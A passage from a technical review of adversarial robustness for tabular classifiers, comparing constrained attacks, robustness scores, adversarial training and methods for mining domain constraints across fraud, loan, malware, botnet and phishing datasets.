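CCFD is the control dataset. Its columns are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, so Zeng and colleagues could not write semantic rules for them. Filtering leaves the results unchanged, which confirms that the filter does nothing when it has no rules to apply. CCFD is otherwise a weak control, because CAPGD flipped no predictions on it, so a filter had nothing to discard. The test data also contain only about 10 frauds, so the scores vary widely between seeds.

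### What the budget and the repair allow

Zeng and colleagues standardise the numerical columns but leave the one-hot columns as 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.1, the entry for the active category can fall only to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1. The repair then sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original category.

Projection therefore restores the original value of every category it repairs, even without a mask. All the valid flips on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov come from numerical columns, and the experiment can't find an attack in which a fraudster uses a different type of card. A category could switch only if the budget were above 0.5, which would be a very large change for most numerical columns. It would be better to limit categories separately, for example by letting the attack change one category per row.

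FraudBench's projection, like CAPGD's own repair, comes after the budget step, so the repaired row can exceed the budget. This probably matters little for the main result. The PR-AUC on Lending Club is 0.105 with and without projection, so the repair doesn't seem to make the attack stronger. One could also argue that the budget should cover only the columns the borrower chooses, since the instalment follows from the others. But the paper presents the constrained and unconstrained attacks as having the same budget, so it should report the size of the changes after the repair.

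"Valid" here means only that a row passes the benchmark's rules. The rules Zeng and colleagues list include ranges, one-hot groups and relations, but they don't require counts to be whole numbers, so some of the valid flips on IEEE-CIS may have fractional counts.

### Rankings and defences

Zeng and colleagues also compare the neural network with XGBoost, a tree ensemble, and with a combination of the network, XGBoost and logistic regression. XGBoost has no gradient for CAPGD to use, so they use Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

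On IEEE-CIS, filtering swaps the best and worst models. The neural network has the highest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost), but XGBoost has the highest after filtering (0.548, against 0.432 for the neural network). On Lending Club, the combined model narrowly replaces XGBoost as the best model after filtering (0.367 against 0.360). XGBoost stays first on the other two datasets.

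Neither ranking shows which model a lender should choose, because the unconstrained ranking includes impossible rows and the filtered ranking is probably close to a ranking without any attack. On each of the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered score is within 0.003 of its score before the attack. The benchmark did not run Square Attack with projection or a mask, so it has no ranking of all three models against valid attacks.

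The defence results do use projection and a mask, except on CCFD, where the attack is unconstrained. The table shows the PR-AUC under attack.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

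Adversarial training adds the examples that CAPGD generates to the training data. It is the best defence on the three datasets with rules, and on Lending Club the trained network scores higher under attack than the undefended network scores when it is not attacked. But the test also uses CAPGD. Zeng and colleagues leave a broader comparison with CAA and evolutionary search to future work, and in earlier tests those attacks found many examples that CAPGD missed.

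Clipping moves any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. This can do little to stop the attack, which changes most columns by no more than 0.1 standard deviations and so rarely pushes a value past the limit. On Sparkov, clipping makes the result worse, perhaps because it reduces very large transaction amounts, which help the model recognise fraud.

The combined model's scores are harder to interpret. The model contains XGBoost, so CAPGD can't follow the gradient of the whole model, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack handles this.

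### Giving invalid examples less weight

Silva and colleagues take a different approach in AURORA, a tool that scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100. AURORA keeps invalid rows but gives them less weight if they are far from the original. It computes a distance $D$, which combines the changes in numerical columns with the number of changed one-hot entries, and a threshold $T$ based on the data. With $x = \max(0, D - T)$, the weight is

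$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & 0 < x \le T \\ \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & x > T \end{cases}$$

For a threshold of 4, a distance of 6 gives a weight of 0.55. Once a distance exceeds the threshold, AURORA adds a penalty to that distance for each invalid category.

The robustness score is

$$100 - \frac{S + M + A}{3}$$

where $S$ is the weighted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, $M$ is the weighted share of changed predictions, and $A$ is the percentage by which accuracy falls. $A$ has no weight, so it includes invalid rows in full.

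Silva and colleagues tested a tree ensemble that classifies network traffic from two numerical and two categorical columns. On 1,000 rows, an unconstrained attack called HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions. Its results had a distance of 147, compared with a threshold of about 4, and the weight reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. The weight did not reduce the rates for the other two attacks, which were 42.9% for a version of HopSkipJump that afterwards rounds values that must be whole numbers and picks one value per categorical column, and 89.2% for A2PM, a method designed for tables.

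| Attacks used | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 83 | 73 |
| With constraints | 65 | 13 |

All four scores are for the same model. With unconstrained attacks, AURORA rates the model "very robust" on average and "robust" in the worst case, although A2PM makes it misclassify most rows. Silva and colleagues warn that the scores from unconstrained attacks show how a user could misjudge a model and do not measure its real robustness.

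The formula also can't give a low score to attacks whose results are all far from the data. Their weighted rates are close to zero and $A$ is at most 100, so the score can't fall below about 67, and AURORA labels the model "robust" even if the attack fools the model on every row.

Weighting by distance also treats some invalid rows as valid. A connection that is half TCP and half UDP differs from the original in only two one-hot entries, so if nothing else changes, its distance is 2. That is below the threshold of about 4, so AURORA counts it in full. The tool also has no rules that link columns, so a constrained attack can combine a protocol with an incompatible connection state.

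A low worst-case score is useful evidence of weakness if the tester checks that the rows that fooled the model are valid. A high score is little evidence of robustness unless at least one of the attacks is good at finding valid rows. The average score is less informative because it also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. In the experiment, the ZOO attack found no adversarial examples, so including it raised the model's average score.

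## Training on valid and invalid adversarial examples

An invalid row is poor evidence about a model's robustness, but it could still help train a robust one. Adversarial training runs an attack on the training rows while the model learns, and adds the changed rows to the data with their original labels. The model learns to classify both versions of each row correctly.

If invalid examples worked as well as valid ones, developers could skip writing constraints. PGD comes with standard software libraries and runs fast. In the malware experiment below, it took 0.002 seconds per example, compared with 45.3 seconds for an attack that edits real program files.

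One reason to expect training on invalid examples to work is that low worst-case error over all changes within the budget guarantees low worst-case error over the valid ones, just as a proof over the box covers the valid domain. On this view, the training smooths the model in every direction, including those in which a real applicant's data could change.

However, training on invalid examples may use up the model's capacity on rows that never occur. Suppose PGD lowers an instalment from 332.14 to 300 dollars without changing the rest of the loan. To resist that change, the model has to rely less on the instalment, even if the instalment helps predict which real borrowers default.

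Training also can't ensure a low worst-case error, because an attack returns only one changed row per original. If PGD always lowers only the instalment, the training data may never include a loan in which the applicant asked for 200 dollars less and the lender recomputed the instalment. The model could then remain vulnerable to that change.

### Three tests against realistic attacks

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained models for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware on unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate, then tested the models against realistic attacks.

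For text, the low-compute attack changes characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. For botnets, the low-compute attack is PGD and the realistic one is FENCE. All of the rows FENCE produced satisfied the botnet constraints, and none of PGD's did. For malware, the realistic attack is AIMED, which edits the program file and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works.

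The table gives the accuracy (%) under the realistic attack. The cheap examples in the malware row come from PGD.

| Task | Ordinary training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
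| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On the botnet data, training on PGD examples, all of them invalid, gave full protection against FENCE. (The paper's discussion gives slightly lower figures than its table, but the conclusion is the same.) It also reduced ordinary performance less than training on FENCE's valid examples did. On Virut, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD and to 0.719 with FENCE. Validity may have little to do with this difference, because the researchers made PGD stop as soon as it found an adversarial example, which is known to preserve ordinary accuracy.

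The 100% figures are for one gradient-based attack, CPGD. On botnet data, CPGD also found no adversarial examples for a network that MoEvA2, which searches without gradients, fooled on every row. A gradient-free search might therefore still succeed against these models.

In the most direct test of validity, Dyrmishi and colleagues also retrained the malware detector on examples from MoEvA2, run once with the constraints and once without. All the examples generated with the constraints satisfied them, compared with 2% of those generated without. Neither version helped against AIMED, where accuracy was 75.8% with the constraints and 75.4% without. Raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference.

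### Direction, distance and columns

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the results to how closely the examples that take little compute to generate resemble the realistic ones. They first compare the direction of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97 on the botnet datasets. It was 0.39 between AIMED and each of the low-compute malware attacks.

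They then divide the distance an attack moves a row by the distance from the original row to the nearest correctly classified row of the target class. A value of 1 means the attack moved a malicious file by its distance to the nearest harmless one. On the malware data, PGD and MoEvA2 averaged about 0.02, and AIMED averaged 42.26.

On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both make their largest change to the number of bytes sent through port 443. On the malware data, the attacks change different columns. PGD changes nearly all of the 24,222 columns slightly, while MoEvA2 changes only those for byte frequencies. AIMED changes byte frequencies and many columns that record which system functions the program imports.

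The average distance for AIMED needs some caution. The paper prints a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED. MoEvA2's few thousand distances are all positive and average 0.02, so they can't vary that much, and the two figures are probably swapped. If so, a small number of files that moved extremely far account for much of AIMED's average. The researchers also limited MoEvA2 to a distance of only 0.1, and a larger limit might have produced more useful examples.

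Still, resemblance to the attack predicts these results better than validity does. Training on PGD's invalid botnet rows protected the model, while training on MoEvA2's valid malware rows did not. But resemblance in direction and distance is not always enough for full protection. The two text attacks were similar on both measures (cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.92), yet the misspelled examples gave only partial protection, possibly because they covered a smaller part of the model's internal representation than the synonym examples did.

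The paper concludes that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. The experiments don't fully support this, because they used at most four times as many examples. But a developer with even a few realistic examples can check whether an attack that needs little compute changes the same columns in the same direction as those examples do, before using much compute on it.

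### Constrained tests of trained networks

TabularBench tests adversarial training more broadly. Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 models, using five network architectures on data about loans, phishing, botnets, malware and intensive care patients. They varied whether the training was adversarial and whether it included synthetic rows from one of six methods. Synthetic rows, when used, made up half of each training batch. They tested the models against the CAA attack.

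Accuracy on unchanged data is a poor indicator of robustness for networks with ordinary training. The five loan networks have AUCs between 0.709 and 0.722, but their robust accuracy ranges from 0.0% to 53.6%. STG has the lowest AUC and the highest robust accuracy. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on the loan data. CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE are three of the methods for generating synthetic rows.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With CTGAN | With TVAE | With GOGGLE |
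|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 32.0 |
| VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 53.2 |
| TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 81.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

(The last three columns combine synthetic rows with adversarial training.)

Adversarial training raised RLN's robust accuracy by 63 points and lowered its AUC only from 0.719 to 0.716. Testing only with an unconstrained attack would not have revealed this improvement, because robust accuracy under that attack rose only from 68.3% to 69.5%.

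STG's robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1% after adversarial training, although Simonetto and colleagues write that the training improved robust accuracy in all cases. The adversarially trained STG detected only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack.

The effect of synthetic rows depends on the network. GOGGLE rows helped VIME but halved RLN's robust accuracy. The paper reports that Cutmix, which combines half the columns of one row with half the columns of another row from the same class, is the best method in 7 of 20 cases. But in its detailed results, another option has higher robust accuracy than Cutmix in every case.

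TabNet's 100% shows a problem with the measure. The benchmark attacks only bad loans that the model refuses, and an attack succeeds if the model then approves the loan. TabNet with GOGGLE refuses everyone, so no attack can succeed. The same effect raises the score of STG with CTGAN, but by less. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that this model refuses about 58% of good borrowers, compared with 36% for STG with ordinary training. For RLN, adversarial training raised that share only from 37% to 39%, so most of its improvement is real.

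The benchmark's public leaderboard has the same weakness. In a snapshot from June 2024, the top STG model for botnets had a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 1.3%, so almost 99% of its alarms were false. The same architecture with ordinary training had a robust accuracy of 95.3% and a precision of 98.2%. Readers can spot this because the leaderboard also lists precision, but it would be fairer to compare models at the same rate of false alarms.

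Across the loan models, the correlation between accuracy on unchanged rows and robust accuracy was 0.15 with ordinary training and 0.76 with adversarial training. Both accuracies count only the attacked class, and robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unchanged rows. When training closes most of the gap between them, they rise and fall together. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that models better at telling good loans from bad ones are also more robust.

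TabularBench has only one kind of adversarial training, so it can't show whether invalid examples would have worked as well.

### Foundation models and the in-context defence

A tabular foundation model learns from many synthetic tables and then predicts on a new table without further training. The user supplies labelled rows as context along with the row to classify. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the loan, phishing and intensive care data. They left out the botnet and malware data because the models accept at most 500 columns.

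Under CAA, TabPFNv2 kept 9.0% robust accuracy on the loans and TabICL kept 10.2%. STG did far better at 52.6%, but four of the other specialised models did worse. An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Adversarial loans made for the VIME network lowered TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

Djilani and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training, which updates the model's weights, with a defence that changes the context and leaves the weights alone. The second defence splits the context rows into five parts, attacks the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context, and puts the changed rows back with their original labels. It does this for each part in turn, for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original rows, so the changes don't build up beyond the budget.

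The table gives robust accuracy (%) under CAA.

| Data and model | No defence | Weights, trained with CAA | Context, changed with CAPGD | Context, changed with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
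| Intensive care, TabICL | 30.5 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

Changing the context with CAA worked best in every row. On the loan data, TabPFNv2's ordinary AUC was 0.710 instead of 0.712, and its precision and recall were almost the same, so the model did not become more robust by refusing more people. The best specialised network, an adversarially trained TabTransformer, still reached 69.9%.

With a context changed by CAPGD, TabPFNv2 classified 94.7% of phishing rows correctly under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, which adds MoEvA2's search. Both attacks use the constraints. As with the malware detector, respecting the constraints did not make the training examples useful against a different attack.

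The main tests ran the search for 100 generations. On the phishing data, the robust accuracy of the undefended models more than halved when the search went from 50 to 200 generations, so a longer search would probably lower the figures for the defended models too.

Djilani and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the changed context stabilises as the rounds continue, but this doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is robust. Certified training aims for such a guarantee by minimising an upper bound on the model's worst error instead of the error that an attack finds. A bound over the box also covers invalid rows, and the model may lose accuracy to satisfy it. Restricting the bound to the valid domain avoids this problem, but requires a verifier that handles relation constraints and is fast enough to run throughout training.

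### Rules that change after training

A model's protection may depend on the constraints enforced during training. In TabularBench's loan data, CAA never changes the 19 columns that the lender controls. A network that resists CAA may still be easily fooled by a dishonest employee who can edit the interest rate, or by a borrower if the lender starts to accept a self-reported figure in one of those columns. Neither TabularBench nor the study of foundation models tests a defence under a mutability mask or set of relations different from the one used in training.

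A better experiment would train two copies of one network on examples from the same attack, run with constraints for one copy and without them for the other, and keep the perturbations the same size. It would then test both copies against a valid attack not used in training, under both the original constraints and a changed set. The two MoEvA2 runs on malware come closest, but they cover only one random forest and one realistic attack.

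## Checking the constraints against data and real objects

A list of domain constraints admits impossible rows if it is missing a rule, and excludes possible ones if one of its rules is false.

A missing rule can lead to invalid counterexamples and offers of recourse that isn't possible, but a proof that covers every allowed applicant still covers all the real ones. If a rule is false, the proof can exclude real people, and this is harder to notice because the proof looks the same as one that includes them.

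*CaFA* calls a set of rules sound if every row that satisfies the rules could exist, and complete if every row that could exist satisfies them. A missing rule makes the set unsound, and a false rule makes it incomplete.

### Where studies get their rules

In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the constraints in 53 studies that each proposed a new attack on tabular models. Of these, 44 took some account of whether the changed rows were possible.

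| Constraints | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Types, ranges and encodings | 38 |
| Columns that may not change | 33 |
| Relations between columns | 28 |
| All of the above | 13 |

Nineteen studies enforce relations explicitly, 14 with rules the researchers wrote by hand and five with rules they extracted from data, for instance through correlations or rule mining. Thirteen studies rely at least partly on a method, usually a generative model, that should reproduce the relations without stated rules. This is a weak safeguard, because in work by Stoian and colleagues that the review cites, up to 99% of the rows from such models broke a constraint.

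People who write rules by hand tend to leave some out, especially for tables with hundreds of columns. Mining the data finds relations that nobody thought of, but it can't distinguish real rules from coincidences.

### Valiant's algorithm

A simple way to mine rules is to list every rule of a given form and remove those that any training row breaks. Leslie Valiant published an algorithm of this kind in 1984, and Sheatsley and colleagues used it to learn the rules for their 2021 experiments.

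In their version, each candidate rule names one value per column, and a row satisfies the rule if it matches at least one of those values. Take a loan table with three columns, which are open accounts (few or many), total accounts (few or many) and term (36 or 60 months). One candidate rule is "few open accounts, or many total accounts, or 36 months". The only row that breaks it has many open accounts, few total accounts and a 60-month term. If the table contains no such loan, the algorithm keeps the rule. With two values per column, the algorithm therefore accepts exactly the combinations that occur in the training data.

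When columns have more values, the rules exclude too much. The relationship column in the Adult census data has six values. A candidate that excludes a female husband must include "male" and a relationship other than "husband", such as "wife". But it also excludes women with any of the four remaining relationships, unless another of their values matches the rule. One such woman in the training data eliminates the candidate. The algorithm can't express the rule that no woman is a husband. A more flexible rule format could, but the number of candidates would grow exponentially.

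The algorithm also needs columns with few distinct values, so CaFA sorted continuous values into four or six bands in its tests. If one band covers instalments from 250 to 500 dollars, an attack can lower an instalment from 332.14 to 300 without breaking any rule.

### Denial constraints

Database researchers use a more expressive kind of rule. A denial constraint describes a pattern that no row, or no pair of rows, may show. For a single loan, the forbidden pattern could be more open accounts than total accounts. For two loans with amounts $L$ and $L'$, rates $R$ and $R'$, terms $T$ and $T'$, and instalments $I$ and $I'$, one denial constraint is

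$$\neg\,(R = R' \wedge T = T' \wedge L > L' \wedge I < I')$$

In words, if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger one can't have the smaller instalment.

A tester checks a changed row by comparing it with a real one. The invalid loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 300 dollars, while a real loan of 9,500 dollars on the same terms has an instalment of 315.54 dollars. The changed loan therefore breaks the constraint that a larger loan on the same terms has a larger instalment. The tester doesn't need to know the instalment formula, but this check is less precise. If the closest real loans are for 9,500 and 10,500 dollars, any instalment between 315.54 and 348.75 dollars satisfies the constraint for the 10,000-dollar loan.

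CaFA mines denial constraints with the program FastADC. It keeps a constraint even if up to 1% of the training data violate it, because otherwise one malformed record could eliminate a true rule. To save time, it compares a column only with the same column in another row, so it can't directly express the rule that a borrower's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts. It can only approximate this rule using values from a real row. For example, a borrower with 20 accounts, all open, could supply the rule that nobody with 20 or fewer accounts has more than 20 open.

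### Ranking and selecting the constraints

Checking every constraint against every training row would take too long, so CaFA selects a subset. It takes the 10,000 shortest constraints and scores them on a sample of 3,000 training rows. The score combines the constraint's length, how much of the forbidden pattern a pair of rows usually matches, the share of pairs that violate the constraint, and the share of rows that belong to at least one violating pair.

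The last two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a table has 1,000 loans on the same terms, and a clerk records an instalment of 1 dollar for the largest loan. That loan then violates the constraint above when paired with any of the other 999. The 999 violating pairs are 0.2% of all pairs, but they include every loan in the table.

The developers chose the weights of the four measures by looking at the resulting rankings. For each top constraint, the program then keeps the real rows that work best for comparison.

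The developers tested several sets of constraints on the Bank Marketing data. They measured completeness as the share of test rows that satisfy every mined rule. To measure soundness, they took test rows that satisfied the mined rules and changed each to break one of four rules already known for this dataset. They then counted how many of the changed rows the mined rules rejected.

| Rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
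|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A hundred denial constraints do about as well as 51,000 of Valiant's rules. A set of 5,000 rejects three quarters of the altered rows, but also 11.7% of real clients, because the few people excluded by each constraint add up. For the other two datasets, sets of 5,000 exclude 15.3% of real rows in Adult and 4.6% in a phishing dataset.

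The developers used the sets of 5,000 for most of their experiments because these gave the best balance of soundness and completeness, weighted equally. That may be reasonable for an attack, but it would be a poor choice for a proof about every client, because the proof would leave out more than one in ten. Even the set of 100 would be better for a proof, because admitting impossible rows can only make the property harder to prove.

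The soundness figures depend on the four known rules, and two of these are doubtful. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, but 0.2% of the real rows violate it. A set of mined rules can therefore improve its soundness score by rejecting married students, even though some students are married. Another requires clients with administrative jobs to have a secondary education. This holds throughout the data, but an administrator can have a university degree. The remaining two rules concern the same relation, that the result of the previous marketing campaign is unknown for a client the bank had not contacted before.

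### CaFA's attack and correction

CaFA first runs TabPGD, an attack that enforces ranges, types and one-hot groups but not the mined rules. TabPGD scales each step to the column's range and rounds whole-number columns as it goes. For categories, it adds up the gradients over all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total, so it can switch categories even though each step is small. In most of the tests, a numerical column could move by at most a thirtieth of its range, while categories had no such limit.

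CaFA then reruns the attack several times, each time freezing the column that contributed least to the result. The final attack changes fewer columns and breaks fewer rules. On the phishing data, this raised the share of results that satisfied the mined constraints from 19.4% to 49.6%, before any correction.

CaFA uses the SMT solver Z3 to correct the rows that still violate a constraint. It frees some of the columns, starting with the least constrained, and Z3 looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. CaFA frees as few columns as it can, and at most half. The solver's input doesn't include the model, so a corrected row may no longer fool the model. On the phishing data, the correction raised the share of valid results to 93.3% but lowered the share that fooled the model from 94.0% to 63.5%.

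The table shows the percentage of rows that both fooled an ordinary neural network and satisfied the mined constraints. MoEvA2 and CPGD also had access to the constraints.

| Data | CaFA without solver | CaFA | MoEvA2 | CPGD | PGD with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 47.4 | 58.5 | 43.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Bank Marketing | 16.0 | 27.3 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| Adult | 20.4 | 32.4 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 8.5 |

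CaFA has the highest success rate on all three datasets. However, the paper's definition of success includes rows that the network misclassified before the attack, which make up 11% of the Bank Marketing data. The lower success rates for that dataset may therefore include few decisions that the attacks changed.

The choice of rules affects the success rate as much as the choice of attack does. On the Bank Marketing data, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of rows with a small set of constraints but only about 30% with a larger one, against the same model. On the phishing data with Valiant's rules, it reached 87.6%, compared with the 60% that Sheatsley and colleagues had reported. The CaFA paper presents this as evidence against the earlier conclusion that constraints make models robust. The result shows that a better attack finds many more rows that satisfy the same rules, but Valiant's rules are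 so permissive that many of those rows may be impossible.

### Rules that are true only of the training data

Every rule that Valiant's algorithm returns holds for every training row, but 0.9% of the Bank Marketing test rows break at least one rule.

The main reason is that the algorithm tries so many rules. Suppose a false rule has one exception in every 2,000 borrowers. The chance that a table of 10,000 borrowers contains no exception is $0.9995^{10000}$, or about 0.7%. If someone had proposed this rule in advance, a table without exceptions would be good evidence for it. But a table with 11 columns of four values each has $4^{11}$ candidate rules, about 4.2 million. If a million of these were false rules with one exception in 2,000, the table would, by chance, contain no exceptions to about 6,700 of them.

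Testing the rules on new rows from the same source helps to detect such coincidences, but not patterns that come from how the data was collected. A table of granted loans contains nobody the lender turned down, so a mined rule may describe the lender's policy rather than applicants in general. If all past loans ran for 36 or 60 months, the mined rules will exclude 48-month loans, even if the lender later offers them.

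Synthetic data make this worse. In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a thesis on network intrusion detection systems, Flood (2025) criticises the field's artificial benchmark datasets for flaws such as highly repetitive traffic. Rules mined from such a dataset may describe only the program that generated it, and the test rows, which come from the same program, will satisfy those rules too.

A rule is safer to rely on if there is a reason for it besides the data. The instalment formula will hold for the next borrower because the lender's software uses it to calculate the instalment. There is no such reason for the rule about administrators, however many rows satisfy it.

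### Judging plausibility statistically

Another approach measures plausibility, or how well a changed row fits the data, without deciding which rules are true. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 11 of the 53 studies took plausibility into account, using methods that ranged from measuring the distance to the nearest training row to limiting changes to important columns. Five others mentioned it but disputed how strictly it should apply. Kireev and colleagues, for instance, argue that it restricts attacks unnecessarily, because a visible change can still achieve the attacker's aim.

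In *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026) propose changing dependent columns together so that the row stays coherent. They also propose detecting incoherent rows by comparing each row with the class that the model predicts for it, whereas ordinary anomaly detection compares it with all the normal data. Suppose an attack makes a model approve an applicant with five recent defaults. The application may look ordinary among all applications but very unusual among approved ones. An extension uses SHAP, which estimates how much each column contributed to a prediction, to look for predictions where these contributions are unusual.

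This can help a lender find suspicious approvals, but it is a poor test of whether a row is valid. An adversarial example's true class differs from its predicted class, so it will often look unusual among rows of the predicted class. A tester who discards rows for this reason will also discard some of the model's mistakes.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, argue that mined rules cover only the strongest relations and miss many weaker ones. They also object to generative models that learn which values occur together but not which column depends on which. Their attack, LCSA, learns a graph of directed dependencies and trains small neural networks to predict each column from the columns it depends on, which are called its parents. The improbability of a row $x$ is then

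$$-\log p(x) = \sum_j -\log p(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j)$$

When LCSA changes a column, it also changes the columns that depend on it. For column $j$, the total change is

$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \left(\hat f_j(\text{changed parents}) - \hat f_j(\text{original parents})\right)$$

where $\hat f_j$ is the average prediction of several networks and $\nu_j$ is a change that the attack chooses directly. For example, if the attack adds 400 dollars to the example loan, accurate networks would predict an instalment 13.29 dollars higher, and LCSA would raise it from 332.14 to the correct 345.43.

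If the networks instead predict an increase of 12.80 dollars, the instalment is 49 cents too low and the row is invalid, but the score barely changes. For a numerical column, the score grows with the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical prediction error. If $\sigma$ is 5 dollars, an error of 49 cents adds about 0.005 to the score. Setting the original loan's instalment to 300 dollars without changing the loan amount would add about 20.7. A statistical score can therefore detect large violations of a formula but not small ones.

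The best evidence for LCSA comes from artificial data, where the true relations are known. In a chain of four columns, each computed from earlier ones, the average squared deviation from the true equations was 0.14 for LCSA, 0.80 for CaFA and 1.59 for CAPGD. CAPGD fooled the model more often, however, leaving it with a robust accuracy of 8.3%, compared with 13.9% for LCSA. LCSA's deviation was 0.64 on a dataset whose columns depend on each other in a loop, which its graph can't represent.

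On real data, Zhou and colleagues ran successful adversarial examples through an isolation forest, which flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest. On the loan data, it flagged 10.3% of LCSA's examples, 21.3% of CaFA's and 49.6% of CAPGD's. LCSA's examples are therefore harder to detect, which matters to an attacker, but this doesn't show that a borrower could have those values.

Zhou and colleagues count an attack as failed if its result is too improbable under a learned model, which can change how well the attacked model appears to perform. In their tests, an RLN loan network had a robust accuracy of 24.9% under MoEvA2, compared with 0.8% in the earlier CAA tests at the same budget. The settings may have differed, but some of the gap probably comes from counting valid but improbable rows as failures.

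Statistical measures are weakest for people who are rare but real. If a tester sets a detector to reject the most unusual 1% of 10,000 real applicants, and 100 of those applicants are over 80, the detector could reject exactly those 100. The tester would then learn nothing about how the model treats people over 80, although models often make more mistakes on groups with few training examples. LCSA partly avoids this by limiting only how much more improbable a row becomes, so an unusual borrower can still serve as a starting point. But it may rule out changing an ordinary 20-year-old's income to a very high one, even though 20-year-olds with very high incomes exist.

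Plausibility scores are more useful for ordering results than for discarding them. A tester can use definite rules to decide which counterexamples are valid, then look at the most plausible ones first.

### From a valid row to a real object

Even a row that satisfies every rule and looks typical may not correspond to any real object. Pierazzi and colleagues argued in 2020 that an attack on a deployed model has to produce an object in the problem space, because attackers can't submit a row directly.

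Suppose a row describes a web address of 10 characters in which "www" occurs four separate times. The row satisfies the rule that no count exceeds the length, but four occurrences need 12 characters, so the address can't exist. Even when a matching object exists, the row doesn't show how to make it. The object also has to keep working, since a malicious program that no longer runs is useless to the attacker.

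CaFA tested this on 11 real phishing pages. For each page, it computed a row that should evade its detector and then tried to edit the page by hand to match. This worked for up to about 55% of the pages. Matching the row was easier when few columns changed, but the mined constraints brought no further improvement. They covered simple relations, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed finer ones between the proportions of different kinds of links. Each page changes the success rate by about nine percentage points, so the comparison is only suggestive.

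*Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) automates turning a row into network traffic. The user specifies, in a language called Vehicle, which properties of the traffic an attacker could change and by how much. A verifier then searches for a row within those limits that the intrusion detector misclassifies. Another program, PackGen, builds a statistical summary of recorded traffic, adjusts it to match the row, and generates new traffic from the adjusted summary.

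Flood's thesis gives the results in more detail. The researchers tested two small networks, one adversarially trained, on traffic from a simulated denial-of-service attack. The imagined attacker could change packet sizes, packet timing, or both. The verifier found counterexamples in all six cases, and PackGen produced traffic with the same characteristics as the counterexamples each time. For the adversarially trained network, the verifier succeeded on 85.5% of the inputs when only timing could change, compared with 84.0% for PGD. The two methods tied in the other five cases, so the verifier's main advantage is its exhaustive search.

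Part of PackGen's success comes from the choice of columns. The rows record the size, timing and direction of the first ten packets, and PackGen can set these values almost directly. Many intrusion detectors instead use summaries of whole connections, such as the average and standard deviation of packet sizes, and changing a single packet can change several of these summaries. PackGen also works best when the recorded connections resemble each other.

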